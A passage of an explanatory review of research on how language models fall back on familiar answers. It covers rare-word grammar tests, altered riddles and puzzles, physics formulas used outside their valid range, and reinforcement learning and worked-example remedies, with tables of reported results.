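| Book | 0.02 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁶ | 200 |
| Reformist, if the model knows it is singular | 0.02 × 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁹ | 200 |
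| Reformist, if the model does not know | 0.02 × 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ | 2 |

In the second row, both phrases are 1,000 times less likely than in the first. This factor cancels, so the model prefers the correct phrase as strongly as before. Rarity weakens the preference only if it lowers the two probabilities by different factors, as in the third row, where the noun appeared too rarely in training for the model to learn its grammar.

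"Their owl" is a rarer phrase than "their own", so the evidence for it from the encoded letters has to outweigh the difference in probability. The low probability of "their owl" would do no harm if every alternative were equally improbable.

The results for seven base models, which have had no further training as assistants, fit this explanation. The average log probability per word of the grammatical sentences was 2.58 lower with the rarest words than with the most common ones. In natural logarithms, that makes each word about 13 times less likely and a six-word sentence about 5 million times less likely. Yet the share of pairs on which the models preferred the grammatical sentence fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points, from between 76% and 79% with the most common words.

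| Model | Common words | Rarest words | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.6% | 76.0% | −2.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.3% | 76.4% | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7% | 73.9% | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.3% | 75.7% | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9% | 74.5% | −1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.5% | 77.7% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.1% | 77.5% | −0.6 |

The words also appeared in unusual combinations. White and Arase checked pairs of related words, such as a verb and its object, and found that 86% of the pairs in the rarest band never occurred in a large corpus of American English, compared with 18% in the most common band. The models' grammatical preferences mostly held despite this distribution shift.

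The average loss is small, but some types of sentence show much larger ones. For the six models in a closer comparison, accuracy fell by 14 points on one type of passive sentence, as in "Splicers weren't readjusted" against "Splicers weren't flounced". The first is correct because one can readjust something but cannot flounce something, and both verbs are rare in the training data. The two verbs also differ in probability, and these probabilities do not cancel out as the probability of a noun shared by both sentences would. Accuracy fell by about 10 points on sentences that depend on the gender of a rare noun, such as "bhikkhuni", a Buddhist nun.

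Rare words sometimes improved accuracy, by 9 points on sentences where another noun stands between the subject and its verb. Common words can suggest a wrong reading in such tests. For example, "man bags" could be a kind of bag or a subject and a verb. Rare words have fewer such associations.

Some of the losses may come from the test itself. Three native speakers judged 720 of the pairs. On the types of contrast where the models got worse, the speakers' accuracy also fell, from 97.7% with common words to 87.7% with the rarest, even excluding the third of cases they could not decide. In a second test, White and Arase asked the models whether each sentence was acceptable. The models' accuracy on the pairs from those types dropped by 6.7 points, or by 4.2 points when the researchers kept only pairs on which at least two of the three speakers had chosen the intended sentence.

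The choice of test matters even more for models further trained as assistants. The assistant version of Gemma 4 31B ranked the grammatical sentence higher in only 58.9% of pairs when White and Arase compared sentence probabilities, but in 88.3% when they asked it whether each sentence was acceptable. Training for conversation seems to change the probabilities a model assigns to sentences presented on their own without removing its ability to recognise grammatical ones, so even a comparison of probabilities can underestimate that ability.

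## Altered riddles: the familiar answer to a changed question

In the cipher tests, GPT-4 sometimes stopped decoding a message and finished a famous saying instead. Riddles allow a similar test with whole questions. A well-known riddle appears with its answer on many web pages. Changing a few words can create a question that looks almost the same but has a different answer.

In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The puzzle is how this is possible, and the answer is that Friday is his horse. Having him leave on Monday instead changes the answer and makes the question much easier, because Monday is three days after Friday and no trick is needed.

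### Thirty riddles without the trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, June 2026) uses the cowboy pair to illustrate a test of nine language models and 100 people. It took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In the version it tested, the cowboy arrives on Sunday and stays one night. In another pair, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, which is possible if they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version, they catch four fish.

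Each model answered all 60 questions ten times in separate requests, for 5,400 responses in total. The prompt asked for one definite answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the answers and recorded whether each response treated the question literally or as a trick. Its marks agreed closely with those of a person who checked 240 responses. The 100 people each answered six questions on paper, three genuine riddles and three altered ones, with no time limit.

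| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models: correct | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People: correct | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Models: looked for a trick | 82.7% | 49.7% |
| People: looked for a trick | 63.3% | 11.6% |

Every model did worse on the altered riddles, while people did much better. None of the altered riddles needs a trick, yet the models treated them as trick questions about half the time, which accounted for 90.8% of their errors on those riddles.

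The models had probably read the answers to many of the genuine riddles, whereas Fascendini and colleagues discarded the few responses from people who already knew the riddle. The scores on genuine riddles therefore don't show that models are better than people at solving riddles.

The scores on altered riddles are more informative, but the design may favour people slightly. Each person answered both kinds of question, so someone who saw a plain question early could realise that not every question had a trick. The models received each question on its own. Comparing the models with only each person's first answer would remove this advantage.

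### Memorised riddles

To find out which riddles the models had memorised, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words of each genuine riddle and asked it to continue the text exactly. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared, in order, with the real ending, and counted a score of at least 0.8 as nearly word for word. All nine models reached 0.8 on a riddle about an echo, while on some other riddles none did.

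They then estimated how a model's recall of a riddle's text affected its odds of answering correctly, allowing for some models being better overall and some riddles being harder. When recall was one standard deviation higher, the odds of success were 1.43 times as high on the genuine riddle but 0.76 times as high on the altered version. At those ratios, an 85% chance of success on the genuine riddle would rise to 89%, and a 50% chance on the altered version would fall to 43%.

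This is strong evidence of frequent-path bias because the same knowledge that helps a model answer the original riddle hurts it on the altered one. Difficulty alone wouldn't explain why a model does worse on altered riddles whose originals it remembers best. A general habit of looking for tricks can't fully explain the result either, because it should affect altered versions of obscure riddles just as much. The extra errors occur on riddles the model knows well, as expected if the familiar answer outweighs the changed words.

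But the effect is moderate, so a general expectation of tricks probably causes many of the errors too. The evidence is also correlational, because the researchers did not control which riddles were in the models' training data.

The table shows how much each model had memorised alongside its accuracy.

| Model | Riddles completed nearly word for word | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
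| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on genuine riddles and the worst on altered ones. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had memorised far less and did 23 points better on the altered riddles.

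The exception is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but answered 86% of the altered ones correctly. The researchers estimate that it looked for a trick in only about 3% of the altered riddles, compared with 78% for Opus. So a model can memorise a riddle and still answer an altered version correctly.

Fascendini and colleagues do not explain this lead. They report that no response used thinking mode, but they switched it off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models on their default settings. The default for Gemini 3.1 Pro is worth confirming, although Gemini 2.5 Pro also ran on its default settings and scored only 47%.

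### The same logic in a new setting

A wrong answer to an altered puzzle could also mean that the model can't solve the new question. This is unlikely for the cowboy but quite possible for a maths puzzle. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) included a control for this possibility.

The "unpuzzles" are 97 well-known puzzles, each edited slightly so that its answer is obvious. In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The question is whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

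In the original puzzle, there are 13, 15 and 17 chameleons of three colours, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can't all end up the same colour. Each meeting changes the difference between any two colours' counts by 0 or 3, so one colour can take over only if the counts of the other two start out differing by a multiple of 3. Here the differences are 2, 2 and 4. The unpuzzle changes 13 to 15, which makes the numbers of purple and yellow chameleons equal. Every purple chameleon can then meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon.

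Malek and colleagues also wrote versions of 64 of the unpuzzles with the same logic in a new setting. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. The table shows accuracy on these 64 problems for six of the nine models tested.

| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
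| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models did better in the new setting, by 5 to 19 points, so they could solve some of these problems but failed when the wording resembled the famous puzzle. However, o3 improved by only about three problems, and it was no less accurate on the unpuzzles than on the originals. The models still failed on 20% to 52% of the problems in the new setting, so resemblance to a famous puzzle explains only part of their errors.

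The content of the wrong answers is more direct evidence. On the full set of 97 unpuzzles, o1 gave 39 wrong answers, 22 of which reproduced the original puzzle's solution almost exactly. It answered the chameleon unpuzzle correctly, but through faulty reasoning. It tried the standard proof of impossibility, found that the proof no longer worked, and concluded that the answer was yes without finding the simple pairing.

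*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* by Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) changes only the numbers in a riddle. Alice has a certain number of brothers and sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is always one more than Alice has, because Alice is his sister too. Over 60 trials per version, GPT-4's accuracy was close to 0% with one pair of numbers and close to 100% with another.

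The researchers also asked easier control questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. Models that failed the main question did well on these, so their failures did not come from misreading the numbers, getting the family relations wrong or being unable to add one.

These results show that accuracy can depend heavily on irrelevant details, but they are weaker evidence of frequent-path bias, because nobody has identified a familiar answer that models give in place of the correct one for some numbers and not for others.

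Nezhurina and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the Alice question. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of that question, but remained poor on a similar one with both Alice and Bob. This is good evidence that memorised examples can inflate a score, but it does not show that memorising a question makes a model worse at an altered one. A stronger test would be to train a model on some new riddles and not others, then compare its accuracy on altered versions of both.

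Some models can handle unfamiliar-looking text. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, scrambled competition maths problems without changing their answers, for example by reversing the order of the words, and told the models how to undo the scrambling. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 largely coped, while some open-weight models lost up to 55 points of accuracy on average. A scrambled problem has no familiar wrong answer for a model to give instead of the right one. The scores also can't be compared directly with the riddle scores, because this prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and the riddle prompt did not.

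### Are the questions ambiguous?

Removing a riddle's trick can leave it with several reasonable answers. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) includes an altered puzzle in which a man and his dog are on opposite sides of a river on a hot, rainy day. The dog crosses without using the bridge or getting any fur wet. The river might be frozen, or the dog might have no fur. If the answer key lists only one explanation, a sensible answer can be marked wrong.

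A well-known 2024 test added an irrelevant detail to school maths problems, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. A March 2026 rerun with newly written details at first found a similar drop, but many of the details were not clearly irrelevant. For instance, if a problem mentions that an item was on sale last month, a reader may wonder which price to use.

The rerun then kept only the 117 of 945 details that another model classified as truly irrelevant. Accuracy now fell by at most two points for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

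This is a good reason to check altered riddles carefully, but it does not apply directly to them. The maths edits were supposed to preserve the answer, so the models' mistake was to change their answers, which an ambiguous detail can justify. In an altered riddle, the mistake is to ignore the edit, and nothing about "Monday" justifies ignoring it.

Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept a single answer to each question, but found that some questions had other valid answers, so their main results count those as correct too. For example, a model may say that the cowboy's horse is called Sunday, as long as he leaves on the day Monday. Accepting only the planned answers gave the same pattern for both models and people.

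People answered 80.5% of the altered riddles correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 86% correctly, so most of the questions must also have a plain answer that a careful reader can find. Ambiguity could explain some of their errors, but not why Claude Opus 4.6 got 65% of the same questions wrong.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried to remove ambiguity from the questions. They made 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and revised the wording whenever a model found an unintended but logically valid answer. The best models still did far worse than on the original puzzles, where they were almost perfect. On the variants, o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. However, the researchers considered 43 variants, including the one about the dog, open-ended enough to write narrower versions, so some errors in the main results may still come from ambiguity.

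The results of Nezhurina and colleagues are the hardest to explain by ambiguity. If the question about Alice's brother were unclear, it would be equally unclear with any numbers, but GPT-4 was almost always right with some numbers and almost always wrong with others.

*A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) reexamines a different language test and argues that earlier work had overestimated people and underestimated models. On that test, both people and the weaker models had particular trouble with questions that invite a reasonable inference. The altered cowboy riddle also invites one, because "How is this possible?" implies that something about the story is strange. But people received the same hint and looked for a trick in only 11.6% of the altered riddles.

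### Could the model assume a misprint?

People who type a slightly wrong version of a famous riddle have often misremembered it, so they may want the answer to the original. The same reasoning can justify relying on a base rate when a damaged business record is missing an event. The most useful reply to an altered riddle might point out the difference and answer both versions, but Fascendini and colleagues' prompt left little room for this because it demanded one definite answer.

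Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this objection in *Recitation over Reasoning*. Their benchmark, RoR-Bench, includes 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese, mostly at primary-school level. In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

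The tested models averaged 73% accuracy on the original problems and 21% on the altered ones, a drop of 52 points. The researchers then told the models that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal wording. If the models had mainly been correcting supposed misprints, this instruction should have removed most of the drop. But average accuracy on the altered problems rose only to about 26%, still 47 points below the original score.

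Some models responded more than others. OpenAI's o1 went from 30% to 41%, so it may have made some of its errors because it took the changes for misprints. However, the instruction's guarantee that the problem is correct could wrongly suggest that a solution exists for the 32 of the 158 altered problems that have none. A better instruction would add that some problems may be impossible.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found written evidence in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* that models sometimes assume a misprint. When a puzzle said that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, a reasoning model treated the statement as a misprint and applied the usual Tower of Hanoi solution. The researchers also altered competition maths problems and tried three reminders, such as telling the model that the problem contained no misprints. With these reminders, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on one set of altered problems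 rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%, compared with 73% on the original problems.

These two tests suggest that mistaking the change for a misprint causes some of the errors but not most of them. Assuming a misprint is riskier outside riddles, for instance in altered physics problems, where an unusual condition may be exactly what the question is meant to test.

### With thinking mode on

Models that reason at length may be more likely to notice the changed words. The reasoning model o3 scored twice as high as GPT-4o on Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' variants, and it had the best score on Malek and colleagues' unpuzzles. But o3 and GPT-4o also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the gap between them.

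A cleaner comparison uses the same model with thinking mode on and off. Jang and colleagues did this with 80 questions based on ten classic puzzles, altered so that the answers became trivial. Yan and colleagues did it for two models on RoR-Bench. The table shows accuracy on the altered problems.

| Model | Test | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Trivial puzzles | 67.7% | 37.2% |
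| Qwen3-235B | Trivial puzzles | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Trivial puzzles | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Trivial puzzles | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | RoR-Bench | 26.8% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | RoR-Bench | 21.4% | 23.8% |

Thinking mode greatly reduced accuracy in three of the six comparisons and made little difference in the others, but in the running-sum test it had protected Qwen3 models from errors in their earlier answers. The usual procedure was correct in that test but is wrong for the altered riddles.

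In one of the puzzles, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so their number never changes. In the familiar version, the rabbits breed every month and their numbers follow the Fibonacci sequence. A reasoning model rejected the literal reading as too trivial, took "permanently" to mean "temporarily", and calculated the Fibonacci answer.

Jang and colleagues also used another language model to classify whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response reflected the altered condition. With thinking mode on, 96% of Qwen3-32B's responses reflected it, compared with 84% with thinking mode off. But only 38% of those responses were correct with thinking mode on, compared with 74% with it off.

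If the judging model was reliable, Qwen3-32B's main problem on these puzzles seems to have been giving too much weight to the familiar answer rather than failing to detect the change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pattern was less clear, because it also detected the changed condition less often with thinking on.

Longer reasoning may make a model more likely to fall back on the familiar solution. Jang and colleagues measured whether each paragraph of a model's reasoning was closer in meaning to the solution of the original problem or to that of the altered one. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution grew as the reasoning continued.

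Stopping Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens raised its accuracy on the altered versions of one set of maths problems from 30% to 51%, but lowered its accuracy on the originals from 73% to 29%. A user would therefore have to know in advance whether a problem had been altered to decide whether to cut the reasoning short.

All the models in these on-and-off comparisons date from 2025. The newest models in any of the riddle and puzzle tests are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer generations have since replaced. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score makes it plausible that current models do much better on altered riddles than the 2026 average of 50.7%. But their makers may also have trained them on published examples, so newly altered riddles would be the safest test.

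### When the familiar answer takes hold

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (September 2026), Wen, Wu and colleagues tested saved copies, called checkpoints, of two families of open models at many points in pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. They found that the models did not progress steadily from learning familiar answers to learning when to set them aside.

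Their closest test to an altered riddle used film reviews with reversed labels, in which good reviews were marked "negative" and bad ones "positive". The models then had to label a new review. The correct label follows the reversed rule in the prompt, while the familiar one follows the usual meaning of the words. On one set of long reviews, the small models consistently kept to the usual labels. Large models often followed the reversed rule, but their behaviour switched back and forth from one checkpoint to the next.

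Another test used variants of a well-known question in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs $0.10, but the correct answer is $0.05. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model mostly gave the tempting answer throughout pretraining. The 32-billion-parameter version began to give the correct answer later in training, but repeatedly went back to the tempting one. Because the numbers change between variants, this tests for a tempting shortcut more than a memorised answer.

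The switches can be abrupt. In one test, the answers to the example sums ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model had to solve the next sum instead of continuing the count. The larger OLMo 3 model was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks remained stable throughout pretraining.

Random noise from single training steps does not seem to be the cause, because one further step hardly changed the predictions. Wen and colleagues suggest that general methods and shallow patterns compete for limited capacity in the network, and that recent training data may determine which the model relies on. In a small experiment, they continued training on data chosen to favour one or the other, and the model's behaviour became stable in the intended direction.

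If altered riddles behave the same way, a model's tendency to give the familiar answer could depend partly on where its pretraining happened to stop. Later training may not remove the difference. Wen and colleagues chose one checkpoint that did well on their tests and a later one that did badly, then gave both the same further training in maths. The earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on a set of difficult science questions, and the later one 29.8%.

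## Physics problems: the standard formula outside its range

Many physics formulas hold only within a limited range. The heating effect of extra carbon dioxide, for example, is almost proportional to the amount added when that amount is small, but not when the concentration doubles. Changing one number in a physics problem can therefore make the standard formula wrong, much as changing a word in a riddle makes the familiar answer wrong. But the altered riddles mostly had obvious answers, while an altered physics problem requires another formula, which the model may be unable to produce.

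In *Physical Regime Changes Expose Formula Misuse in Large Language Models*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 72 cases, which they call mechanisms, from atmospheric science and neighbouring fields. In each case, a standard formula stops working beyond some limit. They designed their test to distinguish a model's failure to notice that the limit has been passed from a failure to produce the right formula.

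### Four versions of one problem

Radiative forcing measures how much a change, such as extra carbon dioxide, alters the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it loses to space. The unit is watts per square metre (W/m²). Suppose that at a starting concentration C₀, forcing rises at a rate S for each extra part per million (ppm). Two formulas give the forcing at a higher concentration C:

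linear: F = S × (C − C₀)

logarithmic: F = S × C₀ × ln(C / C₀)

With C₀ at 280 ppm and S at 0.0191, the linear and logarithmic formulas both give about 0.095 W/m² for an increase of 5 ppm. For a doubling, the linear formula gives 5.35 W/m², but the logarithmic one gives only 3.71 W/m² because it has each extra ppm add less than the one before.

The logarithmic formula is also an approximation. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity Supplementary Material* (Smith, Nicholls and colleagues, 2021) replaces the UN climate panel's earlier 3.71 with 3.75, or 3.93 after including rapid adjustments in the lower atmosphere. These revisions are small compared with the error from the linear formula.

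Ran and colleagues wrote four versions of each problem:

| Version | Carbon dioxide example | Formulas that work |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the range | A small increase | Both |
| Outside the range | A doubling | Logarithmic only |
| Outside, formula given | A doubling, plus a sentence stating the logarithmic formula | Logarithmic only |
| Outside, warning only | A doubling, plus a sentence saying that the standard treatment does not hold | Logarithmic only |

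The change from the first version to the second is an answer-changing edit. The number changes whichever formula the model uses, so if the model wrongly repeats something familiar, it will be the method.

The models answered by writing a short program, which the researchers ran. They accepted results within 5% of the correct value. The standard and logarithmic formulas had to agree within 2% inside the standard formula's range and differ by at least 15% outside it, so the standard formula always passes inside the range and fails outside it. However, a model that used the logarithmic formula everywhere would pass both versions without identifying where the standard formula stops working.

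Three other mechanisms show how large the errors can be:

| Quantity | What the standard formula leaves out | Standard | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowmelt | Snow below 0 °C has to warm up before it melts | 38.9 mm | 28.2 mm |
| Speed on a Doppler radar display | Speeds above the radar's limit wrap round and can change sign | 21.0 m/s | −7.88 m/s |
| Width of a spectral line | At low pressure, the motion of the molecules determines the width | 0.415 MHz | 18.0 MHz |

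### Wrong answers that match the standard formula

Ran and colleagues tested nine open models in 16 configurations, running seven of the models with thinking mode both on and off. Accuracy was 13 to 57 percentage points lower on problems outside the standard formula's range than on problems inside it. With thinking mode off, the much larger DeepSeek V4 Flash was 28 points less accurate outside the range than inside it.

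The drop could come from the models using the standard formula, but also from unit errors, algebra slips or other wrong formulas. The researchers therefore counted the wrong answers that were within 2% of the standard formula's value. These made up 32% to 69% of wrong answers across the 16 configurations and 46% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

For a doubling of carbon dioxide, an answer must fall between 5.24 and 5.46 to match the standard formula. If wrong answers were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a tenfold range, fewer than 2% would fall in that interval, so a match is strong evidence that the model used the formula. The count of matches may be too low, because a model that used the formula but made another mistake would usually miss the interval. In most configurations, between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers did not match, and their cause is unknown.

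*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the group's earlier benchmark paper, found the same pattern in textbook problems. The group changed one condition in each problem so that the usual method failed, and worked out in advance what that method would give. In the clearest case, seven of nine configurations returned exactly the predicted wrong value.

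Any change to a textbook problem might make it harder, so the later study included control edits that changed a geometric detail but left the usual method valid. On a fresh set of problems, edits that invalidated the method lowered accuracy by 12.7 points more than the control edits did (95% interval 4.4 to 21.3).

It is less certain that the models prefer the standard formula because it is more common, since Ran and colleagues did not measure how often each formula appears in training data. For carbon dioxide, the logarithmic formula is well established in climate science, and the problem may suggest the linear one. Every version has to supply the rate S because both formulas need it, and a rate per ppm may lead a model to multiply. These errors are therefore good evidence that models apply a familiar method despite a changed condition, but weaker evidence of frequent-path bias in the strict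 sense.

Most of the models failed on the same mechanisms. The mechanism a problem tested explained 44% of the variation in accuracy outside the formula's range, while the scientific subfield had no detectable effect. Similar gaps in the models' training data could explain the shared failures, as could problem wording that misleads every model.

### Noticing the change and having another formula

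A warning recovered only 0.7 to 8.4 points of accuracy, though it should have fixed most of the errors if the models had mainly failed to notice the change. The small gain also counts against the explanation that the models assumed the questioner wanted the simple formula. Stating the correct formula closed most of the gap, leaving accuracy between 8 points below and 14 points above the score inside the range.

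The models also often failed to detect that the standard formula did not hold. When asked to report with each answer whether it held, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered "no" for 32% of the problems outside the formula's range and 6% of those inside. Its reports were therefore somewhat informative, but they missed about two thirds of the changes.

Recognising that the standard formula was invalid seemed to make little difference to DeepSeek's errors. Among its wrong answers outside the formula's range, 53% matched the formula when the model had judged it invalid, and 52% when the model had judged it valid. This comparison leaves out correct answers, so it cannot show whether recognising the problem helped the model get more answers right.

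Another test comes closer to answering that. The researchers asked the model to judge whether the standard formula was valid, then reminded it of its judgement before it solved the problem. On problems where DeepSeek had judged the formula invalid, the reminder raised accuracy by 2.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 8.4. For Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy fell by 6 points, but the interval was wide enough to include a substantial gain.

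On 17 mechanisms, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 23% without help, 54% with a handbook of 60 formulas that included the right one, and 97% with only the right formula. Since the model could almost always apply the right formula when given it alone, most of the 43-point difference between the last two scores probably comes from difficulty choosing it from the handbook. A user who knows which formula to supply has therefore already solved the hardest part of the problem.

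Some models can also retrieve formulas that they don't use unless prompted. Asking Qwen3.5-9B to recall relevant formulas before solving raised its accuracy outside the standard formula's range by 11.3 points. The same request had little effect on Qwen3-8B (1.4 points). If a formula never appears in a model's answers, the model may therefore not have learned it, or may have learned it but be unlikely to produce it after that prefix.

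A model can notice a problem and carry on even when the right answer is one of its options. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) asked models to judge whether evidence supported a claim and allowed them to answer that the evidence was conflicting. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly chose a side in 44 cases, but in 29 of them it recognised the evidence as two-sided when asked separately.

### Why reinforcement learning needs a first success

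Ran and colleagues next tried to train the errors away. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Here, the model wrote eight programs for each problem, and a program received a reward of 1 if its result was correct and 0 otherwise. Training depends on how each program compares with the other seven:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

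A positive advantage makes a program more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. If all eight programs fail, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the group. If each program is correct with probability p, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is

1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸

The researchers estimated p beforehand by sampling 64 programs for each of 20 problems per mechanism. They counted a mechanism as learned if accuracy outside the range reached 50% after training. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B on mechanisms where it started below 50%, alongside the chance of a mixed group calculated from the formula.

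| Correct samples before training | Chance of a mixed group | Mechanisms learned |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5% | Under 4% | 6 of 32 |
| 0.5% to 2% | 4% to 15% | 10 of 14 |
| 2% to 10% | 15% to 57% | 7 of 9 |
| 10% or more | 57% or more | 10 of 10 |

Qwen3-8B had produced no correct answer in 1,280 samples for 14 mechanisms, and it did not learn 13 of these under any reward the researchers tried. They then trained it for longer on eight mechanisms it had not learned. It still learned none of them, and for seven of the eight, none of about 8,500 further samples per mechanism earned a reward.

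A model that gives no correct answer in 1,280 samples may still be able to produce one. Qwen3.5-9B learned two of the five mechanisms it had never solved, including the logarithmic formula for carbon dioxide. But a rare correct answer may be luck. When the researchers reran the rare correct programs with new numbers, only about half still gave the right result.

Reinforcement learning fixed many of the less extreme failures. On 46 textbook problems held out of training, accuracy rose from 2.2% to 16.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.8% to 54.9% for Qwen3.5-9B, which is close to the 56.5% that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored with thinking mode off. But on problems outside the standard formula's range that involved mechanisms not in its training set, Qwen3-8B improved by only 2 to 9 points.

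Other studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the versions their reinforcement learning started from. On each of four physics and maths sets, problems that the earlier version got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points to the later model's score, after subtracting the reverse cases. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that rare correct answers can disappear during training before the model samples them often enough for training to reinforce them.

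By contrast, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a model on an artificial task of rewriting strings of symbols. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts by combining several known steps into one. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a family of puzzles that a model never fully solved in 128 attempts but always solved after staged training.

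These findings can be reconciled. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains only when the training problems were slightly beyond what the model could already do. In the symbol task, the model earned rewards on easier problems for steps it could later combine. The physics training also included easier problems, but solving them with the linear formula does not bring a model closer to the logarithmic one.

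### Worked examples and a teacher with the formula

Giving a model the correct formula is one way to supply the first success. Ran and colleagues tried this with 17 mechanisms that Qwen3-8B had rarely solved and that reinforcement learning had failed to repair. They had the model write programs with the formula in the problem text and kept the programs that worked. They then removed the formula from the text and trained the model to write the same programs.

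The researchers randomly assigned each mechanism zero, one, two or four of these worked examples before another round of reinforcement learning. They did this in two separate training runs, for a total of 34 trials.

| Worked examples | Accuracy after the examples | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.3% | 55.0% |
| Four | 50.6% | 87.5% |

The model learned the mechanism in 16 of the 26 trials with examples and in none of the 8 without. Examples raised final accuracy by 61 points on average, with an interval from 39 to 83. Because examples were assigned at random, easier mechanisms are unlikely to explain the difference.

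The result for one example fits the formula for mixed groups. At a success rate of 3.3%, about 24% of groups would contain both right and wrong answers, which gives reinforcement learning some right answers to reinforce. Training on the physics formula as a plain sentence had no clear effect (6.5 points, with an interval from −9 to 20), so the model seems to need an example of the formula in use.

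A repetition with Ministral 3 8B found a difference of 50 points in the same direction, but the interval ran from −20 to 94. The comparison group had only three mechanisms, and the model learned one of them without examples.

The second remedy was distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's predictions. Both were copies of Qwen3-8B, but only the teacher received the correct formula. The student wrote a program from the problem alone. At each token, training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and the student's predictions over the teacher's 32 most probable next tokens. The student therefore received a training signal at every token, even if all its programs failed.

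Ran and colleagues tested this mainly on seven mechanisms that Qwen3-8B had never solved alone but could often solve with the formula. Accuracy rose from 0% to 71%. It stayed at 0% when the teacher had no formula or the formula for a different mechanism, so the improvement came from the formula's content.

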